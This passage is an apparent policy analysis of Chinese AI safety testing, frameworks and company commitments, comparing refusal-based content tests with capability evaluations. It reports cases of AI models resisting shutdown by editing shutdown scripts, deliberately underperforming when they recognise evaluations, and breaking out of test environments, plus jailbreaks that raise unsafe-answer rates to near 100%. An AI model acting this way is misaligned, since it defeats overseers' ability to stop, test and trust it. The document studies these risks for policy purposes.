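A model can refuse a task it is able to do, so capability testers try to keep refusals from affecting their results. When CAISI measured the capabilities of leading American models, it used versions with the safeguards around the model switched off.

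GLM-5.2 shows how misleading refusals can be. It refused most of a set of 30 requests that had a clearly malicious purpose. CAISI also gave it ten tasks that involved building an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) but weren't framed as openly malicious, and it refused none of them. A test made up only of obviously malicious requests would have produced reassuring results for a model that was willing to do much of the work of an attack.

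If a model runs only on its developer's servers and reliably refuses to help with weapons, most users will get no help from it. The standard also requires companies to monitor what users type and to suspend service to those who repeatedly enter prohibited material. But a regulator that knows only the refusal rate can't tell how much harm would follow if the safeguards failed.

#### Average score and worst case

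In July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack against a company's network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed all 32 steps of the attack in one of its ten attempts, although on average it only got to step 17, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone gives it initial access. One success was enough to show this, although the simulation had no active defenders and included a deliberate route to the target. An attacker can keep trying until an attempt works. The Chinese standard, by contrast, accepts unsafe answers to up to 10% of the sampled questions, which is tolerable for rude or biased remarks but too high for working instructions for a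 biological weapon.

#### Single questions and long tasks

The Chinese content-safety test consists of questions and answers. In a different kind of test, a simulated cyberattack, the model had to explore a network of about 20 machines and get from one machine to the next. UK AISI and CAISI estimate that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. The model could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

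A set of single questions would not reveal whether a model can do this, or whether it can replicate itself. A model may know how someone could copy its files to another server, but testers must give it tools and a safe environment to find out whether it can make the copy itself.

#### Normal use and determined attack

The standard does not require "red-teaming", in which testers try to get around a model's safeguards. Bit Wise notes that a separate standard on machine-learning security covers attacks on models and may apply to some jailbreaks. Chinese chatbots usually close a conversation after a refusal, which makes repeated jailbreak attempts harder.

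Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, measured how much jailbreaks change the rate of unsafe answers. They wrote 3,100 questions based on TC260-003's risk categories and put them to several Chinese models. Asked directly in Chinese, DeepSeek-V3 gave unsafe answers to between 4.5% and 14.1% of the questions, depending on the category. The unweighted average across the four categories tested is about 9%, just within what the official test allows. When the researchers added common jailbreaks, the rate reached 95% to 100% in many categories.

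DeepSeek has released stronger models since then, so these figures are weak evidence about its current products. They show that a model can come close to the official pass mark under ordinary questioning yet have almost no resistance to attack. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, found a similar weakness in a later version of DeepSeek's R1, which complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

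If a model's weights are public, people can download it and remove its refusals by retraining it or using other techniques, without needing a jailbreak. CAISI did not test versions of GLM-5.2 altered in this way, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

For models that run on a user's own device, the standard requires companies to include a safety module that checks the output against keywords, and to send updates when the device is online. This might apply to some open-weight models, but AI Safety in China finds it unclear how anyone would enforce it. Someone who wants to misuse a downloaded model can run it without the module, so the most important test for open-weight models is one that measures what they can do once their refusals are removed.

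### What the test shows about enforcement

The standard is still good evidence that China could require catastrophic-risk testing if it wanted to. Chinese regulators already tell companies how many test questions to write, how often to update them and what score to reach. Zhang and colleagues argue that these numerical thresholds and detailed specifications show regulators' willingness to impose "capability-based" standards. The thresholds measure behaviour rather than capability, but they do show that regulators are willing to set detailed requirements.

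According to AI Safety in China, companies must submit their keyword libraries and test questions when they register. They must also have a procedure for repeating the assessment after important updates to a model.

The models' answers are also evidence that companies take the content rules seriously. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese, at about the same rate as the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested, but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Ying and colleagues had found a similar gap in DeepSeek-R1, which gave unsafe answers to 15% of questions about core socialist values in Chinese and 60% in English.

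This suggests that companies put the most effort into the behaviour Chinese regulators are most likely to check. Companies would probably respond to a capability test too, which is encouraging for anyone who wants one. But they might learn to pass the test without making their models much safer. The final standard requires testing in every supported language, which rules out one way of doing this, at least on paper.

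Self-testing is a bigger weakness. Companies may hire an outside assessor, but industry insiders told Bit Wise that almost none had done so. An anonymous technology worker in Beijing said that companies can use forbidden training data and hide it from regulators. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated the standard, doubts that the state can enforce the stricter measures when Chinese developers compete so fiercely and release models so quickly.

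This would matter more for dangerous capabilities. A regulator can check a content test fairly easily by asking the chatbot some questions of its own. It is much harder to discover that a company made a half-hearted attempt to find out whether its model could break into a network. The company would have little reason to try harder, since a worrying result could delay the model's release.

Regulators could add weapons to the list as a 32nd risk in the next revision, which would make every registered developer write questions about weapons. But if nothing else changed, the new questions would measure whether the model refuses, and the pass mark would still be 90% for the whole sample.

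A real capability test would also need specialists, whom the current system largely does without. Ying and colleagues left the sensitive-services category out of their study because judging those answers takes substantial expert knowledge. Specialists would also have to judge many of the answers in a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons. A test like the one given to Kimi K3 would require someone to build the network first.

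## TC260's risk frameworks from 2024 to 2026

TC260 cut its warning about self-replicating AI and AI-assisted weapons from the draft content-safety standard in May 2024, but returned to the subject that September in the first *AI Safety Governance Framework*. The framework lists AI risks and suggests what developers, officials and users could do about them. TC260 has issued a new edition every September since, during China's national cybersecurity week. The descriptions of catastrophic risk have become more concrete across the three editions, but no edition requires anyone to test for it.

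The frameworks are a good guide to what experts around the CAC worry about. TC260 prepared Framework 3.0 under the CAC's guidance, and Xinhua lists the CAC's data and technology centre among the drafters, along with the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, research institutes and companies. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the yearly updates help the CAC keep its influence over AI policy. The frameworks are weaker evidence of what MIIT or the NDRC would accept, and either could resist a testing rule.

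| | 1.0 (September 2024) | 2.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Extremists could obtain weapons knowledge that models absorb in training | Calls for research into shared guidelines on "catastrophic risks" |
| Cyberattack | People could use AI to find and exploit software flaws | AI makes attacks easier and more automated | Agents might also launch attacks that nobody asked for |
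| Loss of control | A possible future risk | Preventing it becomes a governing principle | Describes reported cases of deception and resistance to shutdown |
| Open-weight models | Flaws spread to models built on a shared base | Criminals could adapt open models | Users can remove safeguards, and developers cannot repair every copy |
| Risk grading | Recommends grading | Adds grading principles | Grades by setting, level of intelligence and scale of use |
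| Testing | Developers should test regularly, using methods they choose | Guidance for developers, with no duty to test | A drafter describes company tests, outside verification and official spot checks |

### Weapons

TC260 has warned about weapons since the first edition of its framework. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reproduces that edition in English in *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). TC260 wrote there that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, synthesise, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* highlighted the inclusion of such "frontier risks", meaning severe dangers from the most advanced models.

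TC260 did not ask for uplift studies, which would measure how much a model helps people make weapons. It recommended that developers keep sensitive weapons data out of training, and that companies trace how customers use their systems in order to prevent weapons-making. A developer could do both and still not know whether its model can help make a weapon, because much of the relevant science is in ordinary chemistry and biology texts, and a capable model might work out the rest.

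Framework 2.0 partly acknowledged this. It noted that models learn basic weapons theory from broad training data and can add to it by looking up documents. It warned that extremist groups might then gain the ability to make and use such weapons, which would undermine existing arms controls. This is a more serious account of the danger, and it makes filtering training data look like a less adequate safeguard.

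In Framework 3.0, TC260 uses the term "catastrophic risks" in its opening statement of principles and calls for active research into "consensus guidelines" for dealing with them. It also lists threats to "human survival and development" among the dangers that require timely action, along with threats to national security and the public interest.

This wording would make it hard for a regulator to claim later that catastrophic risk is a foreign idea with no place in Chinese policy. But researching guidelines is still far from requiring tests. The guidelines would have to be written and agreed on, they would have to include a test, and the test would then need legal force. Supporters and opponents of mandatory testing could both quote the same opening statement, because it calls promoting innovation the "first priority", as Framework 1.0 did, and also describes preventing safety risks as the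 starting point and goal of governance.

### Cyberattacks

Framework 1.0 treated AI mainly as a tool that could help human attackers find vulnerabilities, crack passwords, write malicious code and send phishing emails. Framework 3.0 has a separate category for AI's impact on cybersecurity, which lists three risks.

The first is that AI lets more people carry out cyberattacks. Someone with little training can describe an attack in ordinary language and have an AI system carry it out, or even build autonomous cyberweapons and pass them on. Defence may also fall behind, because many security systems rely on fixed rules and known examples of attacks, while AI can change its approach during an attack. TC260 adds that uneven AI development could upset the balance of cybersecurity capabilities.

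The third risk is that an agent working on a legitimate task, with no malicious user involved, might break the rules, form an intention to attack and carry out the attack by itself. TC260 says this could cause a large cybersecurity incident without warning. It reports that advanced models have repeatedly completed multi-step attack simulations, broken out of test environments and connected to outside networks.

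Refusal tests do not help much here because they measure how a model responds to harmful requests, and nobody has made one. A tester would need to give an agent an ordinary job, tools and an opportunity to break the rules, then see what it does. Framework 3.0 therefore makes a fairly strong case for a kind of test that China's registration procedure lacks.

### Loss of control

The change between editions is clearest on loss of control. In 2024 TC260 said that AI might in the future acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. It listed this among the ethical risks, after discrimination and disruption of the social order.

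Framework 2.0 added a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. Framework 3.0 keeps it, adds a specific concern about agents, and says AI must always remain under human control. The principle calls for a system of laws and regulations, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, but does not mention testing before release.

TC260 now also lists misbehaviour among models' ordinary security risks, in the same group as hallucinations (invented answers) and attacks through malicious instructions. To complete a task, a model might take system permissions without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive evaluators, hide its abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

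A box in the text gives examples from industry reports:

- Some models kept working after users told them to stop, and changed or disabled the shutdown script.
- Some recognised that they were in an evaluation, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done to get a better result.
- Some broke out of isolated test environments and into real outside systems to raise their scores.

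The last example closely resembles an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that the agents' actions seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation was scored. TC260 does not name any company or model in the box, so it is unclear whether any of the examples involved a Chinese system.

TC260 concludes that such behaviour threatens people's ability to control and interrupt AI, and the validity of safety evaluations. If a model can tell that it is being evaluated and hide an ability, a good result on a mandatory test may mean very little. The test would probably have to check whether the model recognised the test, which the current content-safety standard does not do.

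The preface goes further and describes AI as already showing a self-accelerating trend through autonomous learning and "recursive self-improvement", in which better AI helps to build still better AI. It adds that whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed human foresight and control "needs attention and vigilance", which is strong language for a Chinese standards committee. But the process would mostly take place inside companies before any public launch, when the registration procedure does not yet apply.

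### Agents and robots

Most of the new material on agents concerns more ordinary failures. TC260 divides their risks into four groups:

- **Identity and permissions.** Someone steals an agent's credentials, or its owner gives it more access than it needs.
- **Planning.** The agent misunderstands its task, or an attacker redirects it.
- **Tools.** An attacker tampers with the software the agent calls on, or with the answers it gets back.
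- **Memory.** The agent stores false or sensitive information, which then corrupts later decisions or leaks out.

Framework 3.0's appendix on managing agent risks takes up nine of the 48 pages in the Chinese version, while the guidelines for developers of models and algorithms take up about two. Page counts are a crude measure, but they suggest that the drafters focused on agents this year. Wen Yuheng, the law scholar who discussed the framework on state television, also considers agents the main change. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen explained that models had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, so their online actions now have effects in the physical world.

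Robots and other machines with AI have their own category for the same reason. TC260 mentions blocked or deceived sensors, injuries during surgery or factory work, and emotional dependence on care robots. It also warns that one fault could spread through a group of machines, such as a drone swarm or connected vehicles, and paralyse the whole system. A severe enough failure of this kind could meet the threshold for a catastrophe even if the AI weren't especially intelligent.

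### Open-weight models

In the first edition of its framework, TC260 worried that flaws in a foundation model would spread to the models that other companies build on it. In the second edition, Framework 2.0, it put more emphasis on deliberate abuse, including the possibility that criminals could retrain open models. Carnegie Endowment (2025) identified the abuse of open models as one of the main concerns of Framework 2.0 and described the framework as a comprehensive account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks.

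Framework 3.0 explains more precisely why open models are difficult to keep safe. Users can remove, weaken or bypass the models' safety mechanisms, and developers cannot update or repair every copy. Both are reasons to test open models before release.

But TC260 criticises closed models in the same paragraph. It writes that their makers alone design the safety mechanisms, under rules that may be opaque, and that outsiders struggle to audit the mechanisms and users can't adjust them. TC260 does not conclude that closed models are safer, which is unsurprising given that China's leading developers publish so many model weights.

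In a longer text of the interview, published in September 2026 by the Chinese-language news site 华侨网, the state television interviewer told Wen that Framework 3.0 draws "red lines" for downloading and using open models. Wen replied that safety measures should be stricter for higher risks and lighter for lower ones. Rules for people who download models may help with careless businesses, but they do little to stop a determined attacker. They also don't address whether the developer should have published the model.

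### Grading risks and the regulatory sandbox

Framework 1.0 recommended classifying and grading AI systems and testing them according to their level of risk. It also proposed registering systems whose computing power or reasoning ability passes a threshold, which TC260 did not specify. This approach resembles the thresholds in American and European frontier laws, and it could cover a powerful model even if the public had no access to it. Two years later, China still registers generative AI according to whether it serves the public.

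Framework 3.0 grades risk by the setting in which people use the system, its level of intelligence, and the scale of use. It calls for countermeasures that match the grade and covers the grading principles in an appendix.

Two of the three dimensions, number of users and setting, are poor measures of catastrophic risk. A model that a company uses only for its own research has few users and a harmless-looking setting, and so does a copy that one person runs at home to plan an attack. The scheme would rate both as dangerous only if it gave a lot of weight to intelligence and defined it as measured abilities, such as finding software flaws or troubleshooting laboratory work. Regulators would need capability tests to assign a grade under that definition, but not if they judged intelligence from a general description of the system.

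The framework also supports regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tries out a new product under official supervision. TC260 wants these sandboxes to be flexible, dynamic and controllable, and describes them as giving new technology room to make and correct errors.

A sandbox could give regulators early access to an advanced model and practice in testing it. But its purpose in the framework is mainly to support innovation. A developer that expected bad results would have little reason to join unless regulators required it.

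### Who should do the testing

Framework 1.0 recommends that developers test their models regularly, decide in advance what each test is for, use varied data, combine manual and automated methods, and write detailed reports that propose improvements. This is sensible advice for any software company, but it includes no list of dangerous capabilities, pass mark or outside check, and it does not call for developers to hold back a model that performs badly in testing.

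Framework 3.0 divides its guidelines by stage, with separate sets for developing models, building applications, operating them and using them. According to 央广网, companies are to build safety requirements into every step from design to retirement, while government departments concentrate on rules, standards, monitoring and assessment.

In the same report, Li Yangchun, a deputy institute director at the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, described a more demanding arrangement in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out reviews and spot checks. Li added that testers should update test content and scenarios as the technology develops, and conduct both periodic and emergency assessments throughout a system's life.

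This would fix one of the biggest weaknesses of the current content-safety test, which is that companies mostly grade themselves. Companies would have more reason to test properly if they knew an official might repeat their tests.

Li spoke as if the system already existed. But Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre, which also helped draft the framework, told the same programme that regular professional testing still had gaps. Most plausibly, Li was describing a design that parts of the government have begun to use, perhaps for content safety.

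The framework's statement of principles calls for clear responsibilities for developers, service providers and users, and for a combination of government supervision, industry self-discipline and public scrutiny, but it does not set out Li's three layers. Because the framework is non-binding, it cannot make a company hire a verifier or let inspectors repeat its tests. Li did not say that the assessments would cover weapons, autonomous cyberattacks or loss of control.

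### The standards below the frameworks

If TC260 were preparing to turn its warnings into requirements, signs of this should appear in its technical standards, because a regulator needs a method before it can require a result. The committee has a working group on AI safety standards, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) found that Chinese technical standards plans already included frontier risks in early 2025. The more detailed work since then has mostly been about other topics.

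| Work | What it covers | Do frontier risks appear? |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 work plan | Six priorities for AI safety standards, including agents | Indirectly, through agent safety |
| Report on agent standards | Eight proposed standards | Partly: "autonomy constraints" and ways for people to intervene |
| Draft classification of AI applications | Sorting and grading applications | Only so far as they affect an application's grade |
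| Emergency-response guide (September 2025) | Grading and handling incidents | Not explicitly |

The report on agents is the most promising of these. TC260 wants to finish six of the eight standards within one or two years, according to AI Safety in China. They include standards for testing agent security, for connections between agents, for groups of agents that work together, and for classifying agent applications. A general security framework for agents will probably come first.

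The testing standard could include loss-of-control tests. Evaluators could check whether an agent exceeds its permissions to finish a job or disobeys an order to stop, both of which appear in TC260's box of examples. But the report concentrates on near-term problems, so a narrower standard seems more likely.

The draft classification standard has the same limitation as the grading principles, since it classifies applications rather than the underlying models. One model can power a homework helper, a coding agent and a laboratory assistant. Grading these products separately might lead to sensible rules for each, but it wouldn't require anyone to determine the shared model's most dangerous capabilities.

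TC260 published its emergency-response guide in the same month as Framework 2.0. The guide grades incidents by severity, but AI Safety in China notes that it does not explicitly address frontier risks, even though Framework 2.0 warns about loss of control. The guide applies once something has gone wrong, so it would not require testing before release even if it covered frontier risks.

### Will the warnings become rules?

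The frameworks may be a step toward binding rules. Framework 2.0 has no legal force, but the Carnegie Endowment considers it a possible preview of future standards and regulation. Wen's description of Framework 3.0 as a yardstick and the CAC's role in drafting it also support this interpretation. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* goes further by grouping TC260's standards with a Shanghai AI Lab framework that calls for tests of extreme-risk capabilities before release, and argues that the two point in the same direction.

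Chinese regulators have later taken up some issues that TC260's frameworks raised. Framework 1.0 recommended labels for AI-generated material, and binding labelling rules followed in 2025. Framework 2.0 warned that users might become dependent on human-like AI, and the CAC published draft rules on AI companions three months later. This timing suggests that a risk listed in the frameworks can be close to regulation, though it doesn't prove that the frameworks led to the rules, since officials may have been working on both at once.

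The other reading is that the frameworks substitute for rules. They let TC260 show that it takes catastrophic risks seriously without forcing companies to delay a release or the government to build a testing system. They are also meant for a foreign audience, and can serve this diplomatic purpose whether or not a binding rule follows. The official file of Framework 3.0 contains a full English version, and the title of a September 2026 brief in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* presents the framework as a clue to China's position before a meeting between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump.

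The record on weapons fits this second reading better. TC260 has warned about biological and chemical weapons since 2024, but no rule requires developers to test for these risks, and the proposal to register systems above a computing threshold has not become a rule. China did regulate labels and AI companions, because the public could see the problems, the CAC plainly had authority over them, and officials could check compliance by looking at the product. None of these conditions holds for testing whether a model will help with a pathogen.

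Agents fall in between. They already cause visible problems, and a mandatory security standard for them was on the national drafting plan before Framework 3.0 came out. Of the new edition's warnings, the one about agents that exceed their permissions is probably the most likely to become binding soon. A binding rule would be a real step towards testing for loss of control, though a developer could probably pass the test with an agent that behaves well on routine tasks.

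A general AI law could speed this up. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported in November that China would accelerate work on comprehensive AI legislation, and that it still had no dedicated national AI law. If TC260 is preparing for catastrophic-risk testing, the best early sign would be a draft standard that specifies a dangerous capability, how to measure it and what result is unacceptable. Another edition of the framework with a longer list of dangers would be much weaker evidence.

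## What Chinese companies promised in 2024 and what they have done

TC260's frameworks let developers decide what to test for, so testing before a release depends largely on the companies. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies publicly promised to red-team their AI models before releasing or updating them. CAICT drafted the promises for the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry body that MIIT guides.

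Most of the leading Chinese developers signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The first signatories included the start-ups DeepSeek, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI, and the technology groups Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and Ant. ByteDance signed through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. The others were iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm, the security company 360, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, was not on the first list. There were 22 signatories by January 2026, according to CAICT's research report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026).

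### The six pledges

Each company promised to:

1. appoint a safety leader and a specialist team, set its own "risk baselines", take suitable precautions with open-source releases, and manage risks throughout a model's life
2. have experts red-team its models before each release or update
3. protect training data from poisoning, and users' data from leaks
4. test the security of its software and hardware, and prepare for incidents
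5. tell the public about its safety measures and its models' abilities, limits and risks
6. research the risks of new applications, including "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots

The second pledge, which covers testing before release, comes closest to what a law might require. But its priorities for testing large models are general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A company could say it had kept the promise by carefully checking whether its model gave sound medical and legal advice. The pledges do not mention biological weapons or cyberattacks by the model, and they mention loss of control only in the sixth pledge, as a subject for research.

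The "risk baselines" could work like the thresholds in American and European frontier rules, but each company decides what its baseline measures and whether to publish it. No company promised to hold back a model that crossed its baseline. The signatories accepted "the oversight of all stakeholders" but didn't agree to let any particular body check their tests.

### The commitments made at Seoul

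The British and South Korean governments had announced a stricter set of promises, the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), at an AI summit in Seoul seven months earlier. Each company promised to decide at what point a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how it had chosen that threshold, and publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. It also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below its thresholds.

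Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories. MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, days before the deadline for publishing a framework, as MLex (2025) reported. All three also signed the AIIA commitments.

Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, concluded from shared wording that the Seoul commitments had probably inspired the Chinese text. The AIIA version has more on data security, infrastructure and open-source models. Singer suggests that it leaves out red lines because they might have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it welcomed AI. This is speculation, but it fits what the drafters kept and dropped.

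The Chinese pledges changed in July 2025, when a network of Chinese research institutes called the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). It adds a seventh pledge, on international cooperation. The sixth now includes preventing misuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios", which could easily cover weapons and cyberattacks. But it drops the wording about uncontrollable elements in agents and robots. The red-teaming pledge is essentially unchanged.

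| | AIIA, December 2024 | CnAISDA, July 2025 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Red-teaming | Red-teaming | Risk assessment, and red-teaming for "severe and novel threats" |
| Severe dangers | "Uncontrollable elements", as a research topic | Misuse in "high-risk scenarios" | "Severe risks", which each company specifies |
| Thresholds | Self-set "risk baselines" | Self-set "risk baselines" | Self-set, with an explanation and examples |
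| Promise to stop | No | No | Yes, if safeguards can't reduce the risk enough |
| Outside checks | None specified | None specified in the pledges | Outside evaluations "as appropriate" |

Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) point out in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that DeepSeek was missing from what they call the second round of commitments. A reader replied under the article that there had been no second round to sign, only a plan for future work. The new text attributes the pledges to CnAISDA's members, which partly supports the reader's point. DeepSeek's absence is therefore weak evidence that the company had lost interest.

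Elmgren and colleagues found in October 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled their Seoul commitments, though they describe compliance elsewhere as patchy too. Z.ai still had not published a safety framework when the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, finished collecting evidence in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline.

### Reporting on the pledges

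According to Concordia AI, CAICT followed up on the AIIA commitments by asking signatories to describe their safety teams and test datasets by 15 March 2025. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and pointed to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies as references.

In July 2025, 18 companies published 43 examples of what they were doing. The examples covered the structure of safety teams, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures. This is more than many voluntary schemes achieve in seven months, but describing a method is easier than publishing a result, and a company can choose its best example.

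CAICT seems to have recognised this weakness. When CnAISDA launched the revised pledges, CAICT said it would use disclosure and testing to put them into practice. Six months later, its research report still described such testing as a future step, and suggested doing it through industry pledges, sandboxes and cooperation with third parties. One stated purpose was to make sure companies' disclosures were true.

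The same report shows how little company practice dealt with catastrophic risk. CAICT advises developers to set limits for both basic compliance and frontier risks. Its example for compliance is Alibaba, which has set out compliance points on personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. For frontier risks, it cites OpenAI, whose framework grades dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons. The report is largely about Chinese practice, so CAICT would presumably have mentioned a comparable framework if a Chinese company had published one.

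CAICT also runs voluntary tests for companies. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) says that companies could register for a round in June and July 2026, after which CAICT would issue certificates and publicise results. However, CAICT's report on earlier tests left most results anonymous, so a customer or regulator could learn that some Chinese models were risky without finding out which ones.

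### How often companies publish results

SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, looked for published safety results from nine leading Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. It reviewed 857 models that they had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the main figures:

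| | Releases | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Safety result tied to a specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

Of the 31 results, nine were early and 22 came out after launch. The other 13 releases presumably had some safety information, but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model. Late results are a particular problem for open-weight models.

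These numbers make the companies look worse than they probably are. The count includes minor models. If a developer tests its flagship thoroughly, publishes the results and then releases nine small variants without separate reports, it gets credit for one release in ten, even if the variants add no new danger. The count also begins in 2021, more than three years before the AIIA commitments, so it includes models released before companies had made them. A count of flagship models released since December 2024 would better measure whether signatories kept their commitments.

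Companies may also test without publishing the results. Registration already requires them to test their public services, but not to publish a report, so the 813 releases without a disclosure can't all be counted as untested.

Even so, the count is fairly strong evidence about whether companies kept the fifth pledge, which promises transparency, because private tests don't inform the public. Seven of the nine developers were also among the first AIIA signatories, if Volcano Engine's signature counts as ByteDance's. The count is weaker evidence about the red-teaming pledge. It probably also overstates how much catastrophic-risk testing companies have disclosed, since a published safety result could concern bias or offensive content.

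### How outside experts grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) addresses some of these problems, because it examines companies' current flagship models and also covers American and European developers. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The table compares the three Chinese companies with Anthropic, which got the highest overall grade.

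| | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | D- | D- | F | C+ |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ |

The risk assessment grades are the most relevant to the testing pledge. They cover tests for dangerous capabilities, how hard testers try to draw out those capabilities, uplift studies, and access for outside testers before release. The reviewers graded what companies had actually done, and all three Chinese companies failed.

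None of the three had published a safety framework either. The reviewers said the companies' ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than their own leadership on safety. All three got their best grades for current harms, which include privacy, watermarks and performance on safety benchmarks. Chinese rules already deal with much of this. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored higher than Meta in that category.

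The index relies on public documents and a company survey, so it can miss private tests. Z.ai answered the survey, but Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not. The grades are averages of expert opinion, and another panel might weigh the evidence differently. But a simple bias against China seems unlikely to explain the Chinese companies' failing grades, because the panel included Yi Zeng, who heads a Beijing institute on AI safety, and two Western companies, xAI and Mistral, also failed overall, with Mistral scoring lower than DeepSeek.

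The reviewers credited Z.ai with some preparation for incidents and some safeguards on the internal use of its models. They also found that Alibaba Cloud disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. Outsiders sometimes have to supply information about DeepSeek's models. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a Chinese AI-safety group found that DeepSeek's latest model had better controls than earlier versions but could still disable software meant to shut it down.

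### When a company held back a model

The best example of a Chinese company changing a release because of a dangerous capability came in August 2026, after the index had closed. Z.ai announced that it would wait two weeks before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* describes the tests and the release plan.

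Z.ai had deliberately trained GLM-5.3 for cyber tasks by letting it practise them in controlled environments. Z.ai reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can work out how to exploit real flaws, it came third behind those two among the models Z.ai tested. The company also said that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel.

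As a result, Z.ai delayed releasing the model's weights while it tested and strengthened its controls, and it gave selected security partners access to the model in controlled environments. It also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, which could help maintainers fix them before attackers found them.

This is evidence that a Chinese developer can measure a dangerous capability, tell the public about it and accept a delay. Z.ai also admitted that it would have no control over how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

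But Z.ai fixed the length of the delay from the start, which suggests that it expected to publish the weights whatever it found. Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments, under which a company should decide in advance what level of risk would be intolerable. Without a published framework, outsiders couldn't know what score, if any, would have made Z.ai keep the weights private. The scores were also good advertising, and a company has much more reason to announce that its model beats Anthropic's at a security task than that it helps novices with a pathogen.

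The delay also concerned only cyber capability, although CAISI had found that the previous model, GLM-5.2, answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did. When a company chooses its own tests, it can neglect some dangers even if it is careful about others.

Z.ai argued that defenders need open tools because attackers will have them anyway. The argument has some merit, since Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents after safeguards had stopped American models from helping. Giving defenders a head start makes sense if the weights will be released regardless, but two weeks is a short time to fix flaws in software as widely used as Linux.

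Other companies have taken smaller steps. Moonshot has curbed the use of Kimi for offensive cyber operations. This may stop many attackers who use Moonshot's own service, but not those who run private copies of Kimi K3. ByteDance has set up a safety department, which is roughly what companies promised in the first AIIA pledge. A department can commission tests and argue for delaying a release only if the company gives it the authority. Neither measure by itself shows that the company tested a model for catastrophic risks before releasing it.

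### A Chinese model for company policy

Chinese companies could write a proper safety framework without copying an American one. In July 2025, Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It is the most developed Chinese template for such a policy, and unlike the AIIA commitments, it connects test results to release decisions.

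The framework uses two thresholds. A "yellow line" is an early warning, while a "red line" marks a risk that is intolerable. What a developer should do depends on where the model falls:

| Result | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Below the yellow line | Release the model normally and keep monitoring it |
| Between the lines | Strengthen the safeguards and control who can use the model |
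| Above the red line | Suspend development, release or both |

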